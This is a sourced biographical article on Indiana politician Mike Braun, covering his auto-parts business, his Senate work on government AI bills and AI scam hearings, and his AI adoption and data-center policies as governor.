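# Mike Braun: Indiana businessman, US senator and governor, and his record on artificial intelligence

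## From Jasper to the Senate: education, business and state office, 1954–2018

Mike Braun is a Republican politician and businessman who has been governor of Indiana since January 2025. Before that he spent six years in the US Senate and, earlier, 37 years at an auto-parts company in his home region of southern Indiana. He is also vice chair of the National Governors Association, the bipartisan body through which US governors share policy and lobby Washington (National Governors Association, *ICYMI*, 2026). A governor's view of artificial intelligence (AI) matters because states have passed AI laws, which governors sign or veto, while Congress has passed no general one. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited federal inaction when he formed a group of governors on AI in October 2026 (ABC News, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, 2026). In the debate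 over who should write the rules, preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. An AI moratorium is a proposed federal bar, for a set number of years, on states enforcing or passing their own AI laws.

### Education and the return to Jasper

Braun was born on March 24, 1954, in Jasper, a small manufacturing city about an hour north of the Ohio River. He graduated from Jasper High School in 1972, earned an economics degree from Wabash College, a men's college in Indiana, in 1976, and received an MBA from Harvard Business School in 1978, according to the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, reproduced in Voteview's *BRAUN, Michael (1954-)*. He graduated from Wabash summa cum laude and served as student body president, according to his official biography, the National Governors Association's *Gov. Mike Braun*. In 1976 he married Maureen Burger,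 whom he had known since grade school.

Braun told the Indianapolis Business Journal (IBJ) for a spring 2018 profile that at Harvard he expected to go into investment or management consulting on Wall Street (*Mike Braun emphasizes business acumen, experience running company in Jasper*). Instead, he went home and worked for a few years at a kitchen cabinet company. He called the move back "the most important decision we ever made" in a 2025 interview with LEADERS (*A National Model For Freedom And Opportunity*).

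### Meyer Distributing

Published accounts differ slightly on how Braun came to own his company. According to his official biography, he took over Meyer Body, a struggling truck equipment firm, in 1981. IBJ reports that he started working there in May of that year, when his father owned part of it. Braun and a partner, Daryl Rauscher, bought Meyer Body in 1986, and Braun became sole owner in 1995.

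Braun built the distribution business at Meyer but did not found the company, which was already about half a century old. The Municipal's *Meyer Distributing* (2015), a trade profile, calls him its cofounder. Meyer's own company history also has him starting the business in the mid-1980s, but the same page includes a photograph of Meyer staff from 1937.

Meyer Body made truck bodies in Haysville, a village near Jasper, and later also distributed truck parts and equipment. Braun saw room in the Midwest for a strong distributor of accessories, the running boards, racks and bumpers that owners add to a vehicle after buying it. The firm first supplied retailers in southern Indiana, then expanded its territory until the Haysville building no longer met its needs. It moved to a warehouse in Jasper in 1998 and took the name Meyer Distributing in 1999.

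Braun explained the choice of distribution over manufacturing to State Affairs, a political news service, during a tour of the Jasper complex in November 2023. He said distribution was easier to scale and a distributor did not have to fear "the next best mousetrap taking you out." If a better design takes the market from a manufacturer with one product line, a distributor can add that design to its catalog.

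From 1981 to 1998 Meyer had about 15 employees, and according to his official biography, Braun ran it from a used mobile home. By 2008 it was a regional distributor with 300 employees. The recession then reduced its competition. Braun told IBJ that by early 2009 "all my competition was gone," and that was when he decided to take the company national. In spring 2018 Meyer and its trucking affiliate, Meyer Logistics, employed 850 people at 65 locations in 35 states. State Affairs put the workforce at 1,500 in late 2023. The official biography gives the number of employees as "thousands," well above either count.

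The story Braun tells most often about the company concerns health insurance. In 2008, after meeting with underwriters and agents about rising costs, he decided to self-insure and moved employees to a high-deductible plan, which gave them a reason to shop around because they paid more of the small bills themselves. He says his employees' insurance costs did not rise in the ten years that followed, and he has built much of his health policy on that claim.

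The business made him rich. His 2018 federal financial disclosure, which reported values in ranges, listed assets worth between $35 million and $96 million. He also owned more than 5,000 acres of timber.

Braun was still chief executive of Meyer during the 2018 primary, though he had little to do with daily operations. He expected to keep the title unless Senate rules forbade it. By November 2023, three of his four children led the firm, with what he called a "team of young executives." The trade publication CollisionWeek names Jeff Braun as chief executive.

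### School board, party and statehouse

Braun entered politics after someone phoned his wife, Maureen, in 2004 to ask her to join the Greater Jasper school board. She had her own business and no time, so she suggested him. He served on the board until 2014.

Indiana does not register voters by party, so the best public evidence of affiliation is which primary ballot a voter takes. Braun took a Democratic ballot in 1992, 1996, 1998, 2004, 2006 and 2008, and did not vote in the primaries of 1994, 2000, 2002 and 2010. He switched to the Republicans in 2012. CNN reported just before the 2018 primary that the Republican National Committee's voter files had labeled him a "hard Democrat" as recently as December 2017.

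Braun said he always considered himself a conservative Republican but voted in Democratic primaries because Democrats long dominated the lower offices on the ballot in Dubois County, where he lived. He said anyone who wanted a say in local government voted in the Democratic primary, and that even Republican-leaning neighbors did so until the Republican wave of 2016. This is plausible for such a county, and primary ballots do not show how he voted in November. But he cast no Republican primary ballot from 1992 through 2010, including in years with contested statewide races.

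In late 2013 the local state representative, Mark Messmer, decided to run for the state senate and asked Braun to run for his House seat. Braun won the 2014 Republican primary with 67% of the vote, had no opponent in the general election, and won again in 2016 with 72%. He resigned on November 1, 2017, to campaign for the US Senate.

Two pieces of infrastructure legislation stand out from his three years there. The one he mentions most let local governments form a regional development authority, which can pay for the first studies and planning of a state road. His adviser Joshua Kelley described the model to State Affairs as "skin in the game" from local leaders. The region puts up the early money, and the state transportation department takes over once the project is under way. Braun's own region used it for the Mid-State Corridor, a proposed highway link that people there had discussed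 for 40 years. State Affairs reports that he championed the road partly to improve delivery times for a Jasper company that ships nationwide.

The other was a road-funding bill that raised the state gas tax by 10 cents a gallon. Braun co-authored it at the invitation of Representative Ed Soliday, and his Republican opponents used it against him in 2018. He defended the bill, telling IBJ that a state representative has a plain duty to act "when your overpasses are falling in."

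Braun also faced a complaint that he had written forestry bills for his own benefit. Tobias (2018) examined the charge for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *A look into the business practices of Indiana's Republican Senate candidate*. Braun co-authored a law allowing trucks that carry wood products to exceed weight limits by up to 10% if the driver did not know the truck was overweight, as haulers of wheat, corn and beans already could. He also co-authored two bills that failed. One would have exempted tree-harvesting equipment from sales tax, saving the industry an estimated $1.8 million to $2.7 million. The other would have limited logging in state forests, which critics said would push more logging onto private land like his.

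The campaign replied that the bills affected only harvesters and haulers, and that Braun, who sells standing trees to loggers, is neither. Paul Helmke, then a director at Indiana University's public affairs school, called that defense "pretty weak." His criticism seems fair, because cheaper harvesting and hauling can raise what a logger will pay for a tree. Still, the legislature's ethics rules required members to recuse themselves only from bills that gave them a direct and unique benefit, and Tobias concluded that Braun had not broken them.

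### The 2018 Senate race

Braun declared for the Senate in August 2017 against two sitting congressmen, Todd Rokita and Luke Messer. He recalled that the first poll had him at 1%. He spent more than $10 million of his own money on the race, according to State Affairs. His campaign had taken in $17.0 million by mid-October 2018. The Federal Election Commission later fined the campaign committee, and the committee sued its former treasurer, alleging improper reporting of loans and transactions, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Braun campaign committee sues ex-treasurer*.

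He ran as an outsider in the manner of Donald Trump, who had carried Indiana by 19 points in 2016. Louisville Public Media (2018) reported on primary night that he had attacked Rokita and Messer as "career politicians" who did not keep their promises. Braun told LEADERS in 2025 that he ran because he was "fed up with business-as-usual in Washington" and thought that more people from business would produce better government. On May 8, 2018, he won the primary with 41% of the vote, to 30% for Rokita and 29% for Messer.

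Braun presented his company as his main qualification. A week before the primary, the Associated Press (AP) published a review of his business record, which infonews.ca ran as *Business record, rhetoric of Indiana candidate don’t line up*. The review covered how his firms treated workers and where they got their goods.

In the best-documented labor finding, the US Labor Department identified 26 violations of federal overtime law at Meyer Distributing between December 2008 and December 2010. They involved 25 employees, and the company had to pay $39,402 in back wages, or about $1,600 a person. A later check covering 2013 to 2015 found one violation. The AP also found lawsuits by workers in West Virginia, Oklahoma and California. A West Virginia driver alleged that the company had forced him to falsify log books to hide shifts of 16 to 18 hours. That case ended in a settlement, so no court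 ruled on the claim. In another case, the company acknowledged in a filing that it had fired an Oklahoma driver, who was recovering from emergency heart surgery, because managers doubted he could do the job.

Federal transportation records also showed 55 citations for unsafe driving and 41 for breaking drivers' hours rules since September 2015. Braun's campaign denied that his companies treated workers poorly and said Meyer's safety rating was better than the industry average. Barney Keller, a campaign consultant, told Tobias that the complaints gave an incomplete picture of a firm that had employed thousands of people over 35 years. The citation counts alone do not show how Meyer's safety compared with the industry average, because they do not account for how many miles its fleet drove.

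Imports did Braun more political damage because he had made outsourcing an issue himself. His advertisements accused rivals of putting "Mexico before Muncie" and "Beijing before Bloomington." When asked in a February debate about the parts he sold, he said he bought from American manufacturers and added, "I don't know where they get them made." That is a reasonable defense for a distributor. Edward Alden of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the attack on Braun's imports bizarre and estimated that 40% of the parts needed to build a car come from abroad.

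The defense was weaker for Promaxx, a parts brand owned by Braun's company. In August 2018 the AP bought a Promaxx winch on Amazon that came in a box marked "Made in China," according to 95.3 MNC's *Outsourcing critic Mike Braun’s auto parts company sells Chinese auto parts*. AP reporters used product codes to trace other Promaxx goods to Westin Automotive, a supplier that had received more than 700 shipments of similar products from China since 2007. Braun had told a Republican breakfast in December 2017 that his business was "never involved in anything overseas" apart from some of the companies whose products it distributed.

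His campaign at first called the matter a distraction and said that 95% of his suppliers were American companies, a figure that doesn't show where those companies make their goods. Later that month Kelley, by then the campaign's spokesman, conceded that Braun used foreign-made products to stay competitive and blamed "unfair trade deals" made by politicians in Washington. IBJ's *Mike Braun’s ties to outsourcing magnified politically under Trump* reports that reply and adds that as recently as 2015 Braun had belonged to an economic development group that promoted the benefits of global trade.

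During the campaign, Braun said companies "shouldn't be subsidized by the government," referring to Amazon's search for a second headquarters. But infonews.ca reported that over the previous six years his own businesses had sought job-creation incentives that were set to pay out at least $2 million. In 2016 he voted in the Indiana House against letting governments reclaim incentives from companies that move jobs abroad.

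The Democratic incumbent, Joe Donnelly, was badly placed to exploit this because he, a longtime critic of outsourcing, had owned stock in a family business with a factory in Mexico. He sold the stock only after the AP reported on the factory in 2017. Republicans called him "Mexico Joe" and sent a mariachi band to his campaign kickoff, while Democrats waved Chinese flags outside Braun's events, according to IBJ's *Donnelly family business uses import practice he criticizes*. One import-tracking firm counted 35 shipments from China to the Donnelly family company between 2008 and 2018, compared with 14 to Meyer Distributing since 2012.

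Most forecasters still rated the race a toss-up in the final week. By Braun's count, Trump held four rallies in Indiana, the last in Fort Wayne the day before the vote. On November 6, 2018, Braun won with 50.7% to Donnelly's 44.8%, and the Libertarian, Lucy Brenton, took most of the rest.

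## In the Senate: committees, priorities and bills on AI, 2019–2024

Braun took his Senate seat on January 3, 2019, after beating Donnelly, and served one six-year term. His bills and hearings on AI date from 2023 and 2024, when he was already running for governor.

### Committees and general record

In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), Braun served on four committees: Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry; Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP); Budget; and the Special Committee on Aging. He was the ranking member, or most senior minority-party member, of the Aging committee. He had worked on aging issues before, and the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2022) recorded him as present at a September 2022 hearing on fraud against older people.

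The Aging Committee gave him a platform to address scams that use AI. He was also ranking member of the HELP Committee's subcommittee on employment, which held two hearings on AI and jobs. The Agriculture and Budget committees suited his interests in conservation and federal debt but gave him little say over AI. His two bills with a Democratic colleague ended up in the committee that oversees how federal agencies are run, where he had no seat.

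Spending restraint was one of his main causes. The Senate rejected his amendment to strip every earmark (money that a member of Congress directs to a particular project) from the 2023 government funding law. He argued, as he had since his years at Meyer, that competition would hold down health care prices, and he backed a lawsuit to strike down the whole Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health coverage. He wanted his party to do more on climate. He calls himself a conservationist, and in October 2019 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, founded the Senate's bipartisan Climate Solutions Caucus.

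Braun voted to acquit Trump in both impeachment trials. On January 2, 2021, he and ten other sitting or incoming Republican senators pledged to vote against counting electoral votes from several states that Joe Biden had won. After Trump supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, he withdrew his objection and voted to count the electoral votes.

### Two bills with Gary Peters

In 2023 Braun cosponsored two bills on the government's own use of AI. The lead sponsor of both was Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The committee took up each bill within a week of its introduction, probably because its chairman had sponsored them. Braun was not a member, so he could not vote on the bills in committee.

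Peters introduced the AI Leadership Training Act on May 11, 2023, with Braun as the original cosponsor. The bill would have required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, to provide or arrange yearly AI training for supervisors and managers in executive agencies. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023), the training had to cover what AI can do, its risks, its ethics, and the federal rules for buying, testing and auditing it. OPM would have updated the course every two years, and the program would have ended after ten years.

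The committee argued for the bill partly on purchasing grounds, citing a national commission's warning that agencies relying only on contractors for digital expertise would lose the ability to make good buying decisions. Braun made a more general argument in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' release, *Peters and Braun Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Artificial Intelligence Training Programs*, saying that government leaders must "recognize the benefits and risks of this tool."

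Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's ranking member, negotiated changes before the vote. The changes required the course to cover the danger of agencies using AI for censorship and surveillance, and let Congress ask OPM who had written the training materials. Paul still voted no, and the committee approved the bill 9–1 on May 17. Three other Republicans opposed it by proxy, but proxy votes did not count in the tally. All four had backed Paul's failed amendment to require an audit of censorship and surveillance at the Department of Homeland Security, so their opposition may have had more to do with that department than with training managers.

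The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the program would need five full-time employees and cost $10 million through 2028. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on November 2, 2023. Congress Docket's page on the bill, *AI Leadership Training Act*, shows no later action.

The Transparent Automated Governance Act went further, because it would have given members of the public something to use against an agency. Peters introduced it on June 7, 2023, with Braun and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, as original cosponsors. The committee's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023) lays out how it would have worked. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which coordinates policy across the executive branch, would have had 270 days to write guidance, and agencies would have had another 270 days to carry it out. Under that guidance, agencies would have had to:

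- tell people in plain language when they were dealing with certain automated systems;
- tell people when an agency had used such a system to make, or help make, a "critical decision" about them;
- offer an appeal to anyone who believed that an adverse decision was wrong, with a review by a human being.

Critical decisions included those on jobs, financial aid, health care and government benefits, according to Nextgov's *Are government decisions being made by AI?* (2023). OMB could have added other kinds of decision and exempted some systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would have checked compliance within two years, but the committee's report describes no penalty for agencies that did not comply. The act would have expired after ten years.

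The sponsors could point to failures of automated systems in government. *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Require Transparency*, from the Office of Senator Gary Peters, cites a study of an automated Internal Revenue Service system that was more likely to recommend Black taxpayers than white taxpayers for audits. The committee also cited a border agency app whose facial recognition failed to register many asylum seekers with darker skin, and algorithms in at least a dozen states that wrongly cut off Medicaid help for thousands of people with disabilities. In at least one state, officials told applicants that the formula was a trade secret.

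The bill would not have fixed the most striking of these, the Medicaid case, because states run those eligibility systems and the bill put duties only on federal agencies.

The committee approved the bill 10–1 on June 14, with Republicans including Josh Hawley and Rick Scott voting for it this time. Paul again cast the only no vote, saying the bill would "lead to an expansion of the Federal bureaucracy," MeriTalk reported. CBO expected it to cost less than $500,000, mainly because the Biden administration's existing orders and memorandums would already satisfy most of its requirements. The bill would therefore have changed less than its text suggests. Its value would have been in making those requirements more lasting, because a new president can withdraw a memorandum but not a statute.

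Clay Higgins of Louisiana sponsored a similar proposal in the House, explaining, "I don't trust the government, and I don't trust AI," according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses* (2024). The Senate bill reached the calendar but went no further, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct in its entry *TAG Act*.

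### The hearing on AI scams

On November 16, 2023, the Senate Special Committee on Aging questioned four witnesses about scammers' use of AI (transcript in *Modern Scams*, 2024). Older Americans had reported losing more than $1.6 billion to fraud in 2022. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that the true figure could be as high as $48.4 billion, because many victims never report the fraud.

Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told the senators about a phone call in his son's voice. The caller was crying and said he had hit a pregnant woman's car and was in jail. A man who said he was a public defender named Barry Goldstein then asked for $9,000 in bail, payable in cash at a kiosk that turned out to convert it into Bitcoin. The calls all came within two minutes. Schildhorn avoided paying only because he phoned his daughter-in-law, and his son called back on video to show that his nose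 was not broken. The police would not help because Schildhorn had lost no money, and the FBI told him that it could not recover cryptocurrency or trace burner phones. Another 20 to 25 people whom "Goldstein" had contacted later called Schildhorn.

Steve Weisman, who teaches white-collar crime at Bentley University, said that criminals had run this kind of scam for about 14 years but that voice cloning had made it worse. Scammers can copy a voice from as little as 30 seconds of audio from social media or a voicemail greeting. AI has also removed the bad grammar that used to give away many fraudulent emails from abroad. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, testified that AI made deceptive material cheaper and faster to produce. Braun introduced Tahir Ekin, a health care fraud specialist at Texas State University, who described how similar technology can pick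 out suspicious transactions among billions.

Braun argued that the government has to use AI to defend people against it. In his prepared text, *If we do not embrace AI*, Braun (2023) cited cancer detection and bank fraud detection among the technology's benefits, and noted that companies had used machine learning against fraud since the 1990s. At the hearing he predicted that scams like those the committee had just heard about would get worse. He objected to colleagues' calls for a "heavy handed Federal approach" and said he was "very concerned that we don't smother it."

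Two of the four witnesses wanted Congress to do more. Weisman called regulation critical, though he conceded that scammers may largely ignore regulators. Romanoff asked Congress to set common standards before the states adopted differing ones.

The testimony supported Braun's case as it applied to banks and public programs, which hold records of past transactions that software can search for odd patterns. It offered much less help to someone in Schildhorn's position. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether any technology could help a person at home check a relative's voice on the phone. Romanoff could not name such a product and recommended a family password.

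### An algorithm for Medicare fraud

Braun used the hearing to announce his own AI bill. He introduced the Medicare Transaction Fraud Prevention Act on January 18, 2024, with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for older Americans and some people with disabilities. The bill was modeled on the alerts credit card companies send about unusual purchases.

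The Senate's *Medicare Transaction Fraud Prevention Act* (2024) describes a two-year pilot limited to medical equipment and laboratory tests. An algorithm would score each claim from 1 (least risky) to 99 (most risky). Warning signs could include a supplier with no previous relationship to the patient, an unusual volume of claims in one area, or a recent change of ownership. If a score passed a set threshold, officials would review the claim, and the patient could confirm or dispute it by phone or email. A payment could be suspended only through human review.

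Officials would have had to test the algorithm before using it, taking into account the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022. Braun objected to heavy federal regulation of AI but was willing to write safeguards into a system the government would run.

The pilot would have covered only patients who had chosen to receive electronic notices, about 5% of beneficiaries according to the Office of Senator Bill Cassidy's *Cassidy, Braun Introduce Bill to Target Medicare Fraud* (2024). It had no authorized funding, according to MDedge's *Federal Bill Seeks AI Tools*. One critic told MDedge that the focus on equipment could lead to denials of power wheelchairs for people with conditions such as multiple sclerosis. Taghi Khoshgoftaar, who studies AI and Medicare fraud at Florida Atlantic University, liked the idea of involving patients.

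Patient involvement was the newest part of the plan. Ekin had told Braun at the hearing that Medicare had been able to use predictive algorithms since 2011, but mostly looked for fraud after paying the claim and then struggled to get the money back. It did not feed patients' responses into its models, which made them slower to adapt. Braun slightly overstated the problem at the hearing when he put fraud at $60 billion a year, because his prepared text attributed that sum to fraud and payment errors together.

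The bill went to the Finance Committee on the day Braun introduced it and got no further, according to Congress Docket's *Medicare Transaction Fraud Prevention Act*. In June 2025, after Braun had left the Senate, four senators from both parties, including Cassidy, revived it as the U.S. Senate's *Medicare Transaction Fraud Prevention Act* (2025).

### Jobs and the developers' warnings

Braun spoke most broadly about AI in the employment subcommittee, where he worked with its chairman, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had also run businesses. At the first hearing, on October 31, 2023, Braun recalled that Meyer once took orders by hand on a RadioShack system and now employed its own programmers. He said the company had "quit saying no" to new technology because it had set Meyer apart from competitors. His remarks are in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions'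 *AI and the Future of Work* (2024).

Braun had never seen the makers of a product give as many warnings about it as the makers of AI did, and he said those warnings "should give you pause." He still wanted to "err on the side of letting it breathe," with some framework of "common sense regulation."

Braun also asked Bradford Newman, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, that day how Washington and the states should divide the work of regulation. Newman replied that the federal government should "occupy the field" with one set of rules, which would preempt state laws. Braun said that he and Hickenlooper would look at an earlier House draft, but did not say whether he agreed. He then asked which malicious uses of AI worried Newman most, and Newman listed foreign influence operations, faked voices and images, election interference and cyberattacks. Turning to job training, Braun was impressed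 that almost half of the entry-level jobs at Accenture, a consulting firm that planned to double its data and AI staff to 80,000, did not require a four-year degree.

In early 2024, Hickenlooper and Braun (2024) wrote to the Department of Labor to ask how it would help workers whose jobs AI disrupted and which federal laws might need updating. They requested an answer by March 18.

Braun returned to the warnings at the subcommittee's second hearing, on September 25, 2024 (Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, *Reading the Room*, 2025). He paraphrased AI's developers as saying "we would actually like it to be regulated" and said that the technology would need "a different type of framework." He added that any role for Congress should follow careful study and advice from nonpartisan experts. The only legislation he described was the training bill with Peters, which he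 called "a small step."

That is the closest he is known to have come to addressing the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He took the developers' warnings seriously but did not say in either opening statement what they feared, and no Senate statement by him on testing or restricting such models has been found. His three bills dealt with how the government uses AI and how it catches fraud, and none imposed any duty on the companies that build the models.

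## Governor of Indiana: AI adoption, data centers and electricity costs, 2024–2026

Braun ran for governor in 2024 instead of seeking a second Senate term. The Republican incumbent, Eric Holcomb, had reached his term limit, and six candidates ran in the party's May 7 primary. Braun had Donald Trump's endorsement and won with 39.6% of the vote. Lieutenant Governor Suzanne Crouch took 21.8%, and Brad Chambers, a former state commerce secretary who had raised slightly more money than Braun, took 17.5%.

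In Indiana, party conventions choose the nominees for lieutenant governor. Braun wanted Julie McGuire, a state representative whom Trump also endorsed, but on June 15 the delegates picked Micah Beckwith, a pastor, by 891 votes to 828. According to *Braun ‘fired up’ to seek second term in 2028* (Kelly, 2026), Braun and Beckwith have worked largely apart in office, and reporters regularly ask Braun about controversial things Beckwith says or does.

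On November 5 Braun beat the Democrat, Jennifer McCormick, a former state superintendent of public instruction, by 54.4% to 41.1%. At 70, he was the oldest person Indiana had ever elected governor.

### The altered rally photograph

The race had looked closer in September. A poll paid for by the Democratic Governors Association showed McCormick three points behind, though an Emerson College poll showed Braun ahead by 11. On September 30, his campaign released a television ad attacking McCormick as a liberal, part of a $1 million airtime purchase.

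Braun's advertisement used an altered photograph of McCormick in front of just under three dozen supporters at an event in South Bend. WFYI's *Braun hits McCormick with negative, digitally altered ad in governor's race* (2024) describes how the campaign signs they were holding were changed to read "No Gas Stoves!" A South Bend Tribune journalist took the original picture in May 2023, according to ABC News' *A down-ballot candidate from the right throws a wrench*. The advertisement claimed that McCormick supported banning gas stoves. This claim seems to have come from her support for the United States Climate Alliance, a group that has called for curbing their use in homes, which is well short of a ban.

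Earlier that year, the Indiana General Assembly had passed *House Enrolled Act No. 1133* (2024), a law on altered campaign media. It applies to "fabricated media," which includes a recording or image altered without the subject's consent. The alteration must give a materially inaccurate picture of the person's speech, appearance or conduct, and a reasonable viewer must be unable to detect it. It counts even if nobody used AI to make it. The definition also covers lifelike artificial imitations.

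The law allows such images, but whoever pays for an advertisement containing fabricated media of a candidate must add the words "Elements of this media have been digitally altered or artificially generated." In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout. The act sets no fine, but if the notice is missing, the candidate can sue for actual damages, a court order and legal costs.

The version first sent to television stations had no such notice. Joshua Kelley, by then a senior adviser to the campaign, said that staff had sent the wrong version by mistake and were replacing it. The corrected version went out the same day, but the original had already run at least 40 times over a few hours, according to the Indiana Democratic Party's *Mike Braun TV Advertisement Used Digitally Altered Media Without Disclaimer*. Kelley also called Braun "the first candidate to comply with this new law,"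 although the original version had aired in breach of it.

McCormick's campaign manager, Kelly Wittman, called the image dishonest with or without a disclaimer. Two days later Braun said that he would restore the original photograph. He said he had not decided to doctor the image and that the advertisement had "looked OK" when he first reviewed it, according to IPB News' *Republican Mike Braun to replace falsified image in attack ad* (2024). But in an exchange with McCormick that month, he said the "only misstep" was the missing disclaimer, according to Howey's *Braun, McCormick spar over TV ads, abortion*. That is hard to reconcile with his decision to restore the photograph, since the law required only the disclaimer. Braun never fully explained why he went further.

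### General record as governor

Braun has made the cost of living his main theme. In 2025 he championed a property tax law that saves homeowners up to $300. Critics say the savings come at the expense of schools and local governments, while others wanted deeper cuts. He once co-authored an increase in state gasoline taxes but has suspended them since spring 2026. He replaced members of the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, which sets electricity rates, and urged it to reject increases, but Kelly reports that this has changed little because statute and precedent bind the commission. The 2025 state budget gave him control of all appointments to Indiana University's board of trustees. Alumni used to elect some of its members. He also called a special session that year to redraw the state's congressional districts early, but the effort failed.

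### IN AI

On April 28, 2026, Braun announced IN AI, a program to speed the use of AI in Indiana companies, saying he wanted Indiana to be "the most AI-ready state in the nation." The program is run by the CEOs of Indiana Corporate Partnership (CICP), a group of business leaders. It offers employers one place to find out where AI could improve their operations, get technical support and meet people who can do the work. It gives priority to small "main street" businesses and is expected to reach more than one million residents, according to the Indiana Governor's Office's *Governor Braun Announces IN AI to Grow Jobs and Wages* (2026).

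About 27% of working-age people in Indiana use AI, compared with 31.3% nationally, and the state ranks 35th. The rate is 15.5% in the state's rural areas and above 45% in the counties that are home to Purdue and Indiana University. These figures come from a Microsoft report described in Axios' *Braun bets on AI to boost Hoosier businesses amid growing backlash*, and they support the program's emphasis on small businesses outside the big cities.

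AI companies have joined in. Google plans workshops for about 10,000 Indiana businesses, and in June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scheduled a half-day class in Indianapolis for about 100 small-business leaders. Both companies sell AI products and stand to gain if more Indiana firms use them.

At the launch of IN AI, reporters repeatedly asked Braun how the state would pay for it, and he said funding would depend on state cash flow and the economy. The Indiana Economic Development Corporation, the state's business-recruitment agency, will spend $1.6 million over five years, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *State’s AI initiative sounds promising for companies both big and small* (2026). CICP plans to add its own money and some from industry and philanthropy.

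The same editorial compares IN AI with an earlier program that gave manufacturers matching grants of up to $200,000 for automation, robotics and data analytics. That program had grown to $20 million a year and awarded a total of $79.8 million in 85 of the state's 92 counties before lawmakers and Braun eliminated it in a tight budget. The state's five-year commitment to IN AI is less than a tenth of what the older program spent in one year. Workshops cost less than machinery, but a company that learns at a workshop what it needs will now have to find the money elsewhere.

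Braun justified the program with figures showing productivity gains at companies that had adopted AI, according to Indiana Public Media's *Braun says AI can help Indiana businesses, launches new initiative*. It is unclear which figures he used or where he got them. One may be the "14.8% Labor Productivity Growth" on IN AI's website, which appears above a claim that AI increases output per worker across sectors. CICP attributes the number to its own dashboard on advanced industries. It appears beside the state's median household income and gross domestic product, so it is probably a general economic statistic. Without a comparison of firms that do and don't use AI, it cannot show how much of the growth AI caused.

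The best concrete example at the launch came from Jasper Group, a furniture manufacturer. Its chief information officer, Chad Harter, said the company used AI to extract information from old engineering documents with 90% accuracy, saving five months of manual work. Someone presumably still has to find the errors. Indiana Public Media contrasted such claims with a Fortune report that few companies had seen any real productivity gains from AI.

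It also raised experts' warnings that AI could lead companies to cut staff. Braun called AI an opportunity and said people need not embrace something new without question, "but if you avoid it, you might regret it down the road." His commerce secretary, David Adams, said the program was about "equipping people, not replacing them."

In summer 2026, two Indiana workforce experts testified to the Senate's employment subcommittee, where Braun had once been the ranking member. They had not seen AI eliminate a significant number of Indiana jobs, but they said it was disrupting early-career paths, according to *AI’s biggest impact to Hoosier jobs is at the entry level* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. They also wanted better federal data. A program that helps existing firms get more from their current staff may not help graduates find a first job.

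CICP's *AI Readiness Index* reports early results for IN AI, including 4,000 in-person participants, 500 companies engaged and 2.4 million "digital impressions." Impressions are views, and one person can account for many, so the total is weak evidence of progress toward a million residents. The index also reports that 75% of participating companies are past the experimental stage with AI. However, the companies rated themselves, and those that attend AI workshops are probably keener on the technology than most.

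### AI in state government

In October 2026 Braun promoted an AI tool at the Department of Workforce Development, which handles unemployment benefits. The tool, built on Google's Gemini model, rewrites official documents in plain language. Staff use it for a first draft, and a person checks each document for accuracy, meaning and legal compliance before publication.

Unemployment letters are a sensible place to start, since some exist in more than 100 versions, depending on the claimant's circumstances. The department is moving decisions, benefit amounts and deadlines to more prominent places and putting appeal instructions under headings such as "What if I disagree?" Braun had cosponsored a Senate bill with similar aims, to require plain notices and a way to appeal when federal agencies used automated systems. The Indiana tool is a lower-risk use of AI than the systems in that bill because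 it edits letters and doesn't decide claims.

By October, the department had processed about half of its documents and released 58, according to WBIW's *Governor Braun makes government more efficient with AI-powered tool* (2026). The department expected clearer letters to reduce phone calls, filing errors and unnecessary appeals, but it had not yet measured these effects. It planned to track them as it released more documents.

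### Data centers and local opposition

Braun wants Indiana to host AI data centers as well as use AI. In an interview that WIBC reported, probably from mid-2025, he said that data centers were essential "if we want to be a player in AI." He warned that China would try to get there first and that a slow start would leave the United States "catching up for decades."

Braun was surprised to learn that a single data center can use up to one gigawatt of electricity, and said no state had that much capacity readily available. He would prefer to meet the demand with small modular nuclear reactors, but they are still years away. Until then, he supports a mix of coal, natural gas, wind and solar power.

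The case for building a data center in a particular Indiana county depends on tax revenue, jobs and the effect on electricity bills. Competition with China is a reason for the United States to build data centers, but one in another state would serve that purpose as well.

Developers proposed about five dozen large AI data centers in Indiana over two years, according to a tracker kept by the Citizens Action Coalition, which campaigns for utility customers. Many residents objected, often because they blamed the projects for rising bills. In July 2026, at least 17 counties had temporary moratoriums on data centers. By November, 36 of the state's 92 counties had moratoriums or bans, according to *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (Gerber, 2026). The number clearly rose, although the two counts may use slightly different definitions.

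### Tax breaks

Braun has responded by opposing tax abatements for data centers. These abatements are temporary property tax cuts that local governments grant to attract projects. In August 2026 he said Indiana would no longer offer them to data centers (Hicks, 2026, *State and local officials speak on data centers*). On November 16 he repeated that data centers should not get local abatements, but he still supported the projects. "These are the richest companies in the world," he said. "They should be enhancing the community."

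Braun's August statement expressed a preference more than it set policy, because local bodies make these decisions. In September, an Indianapolis development commission approved a $240 million tax break for Sabey Data Centers. Two months later, a City-County Council committee recommended rejecting about $113 million in tax breaks for another developer, DC Blox.

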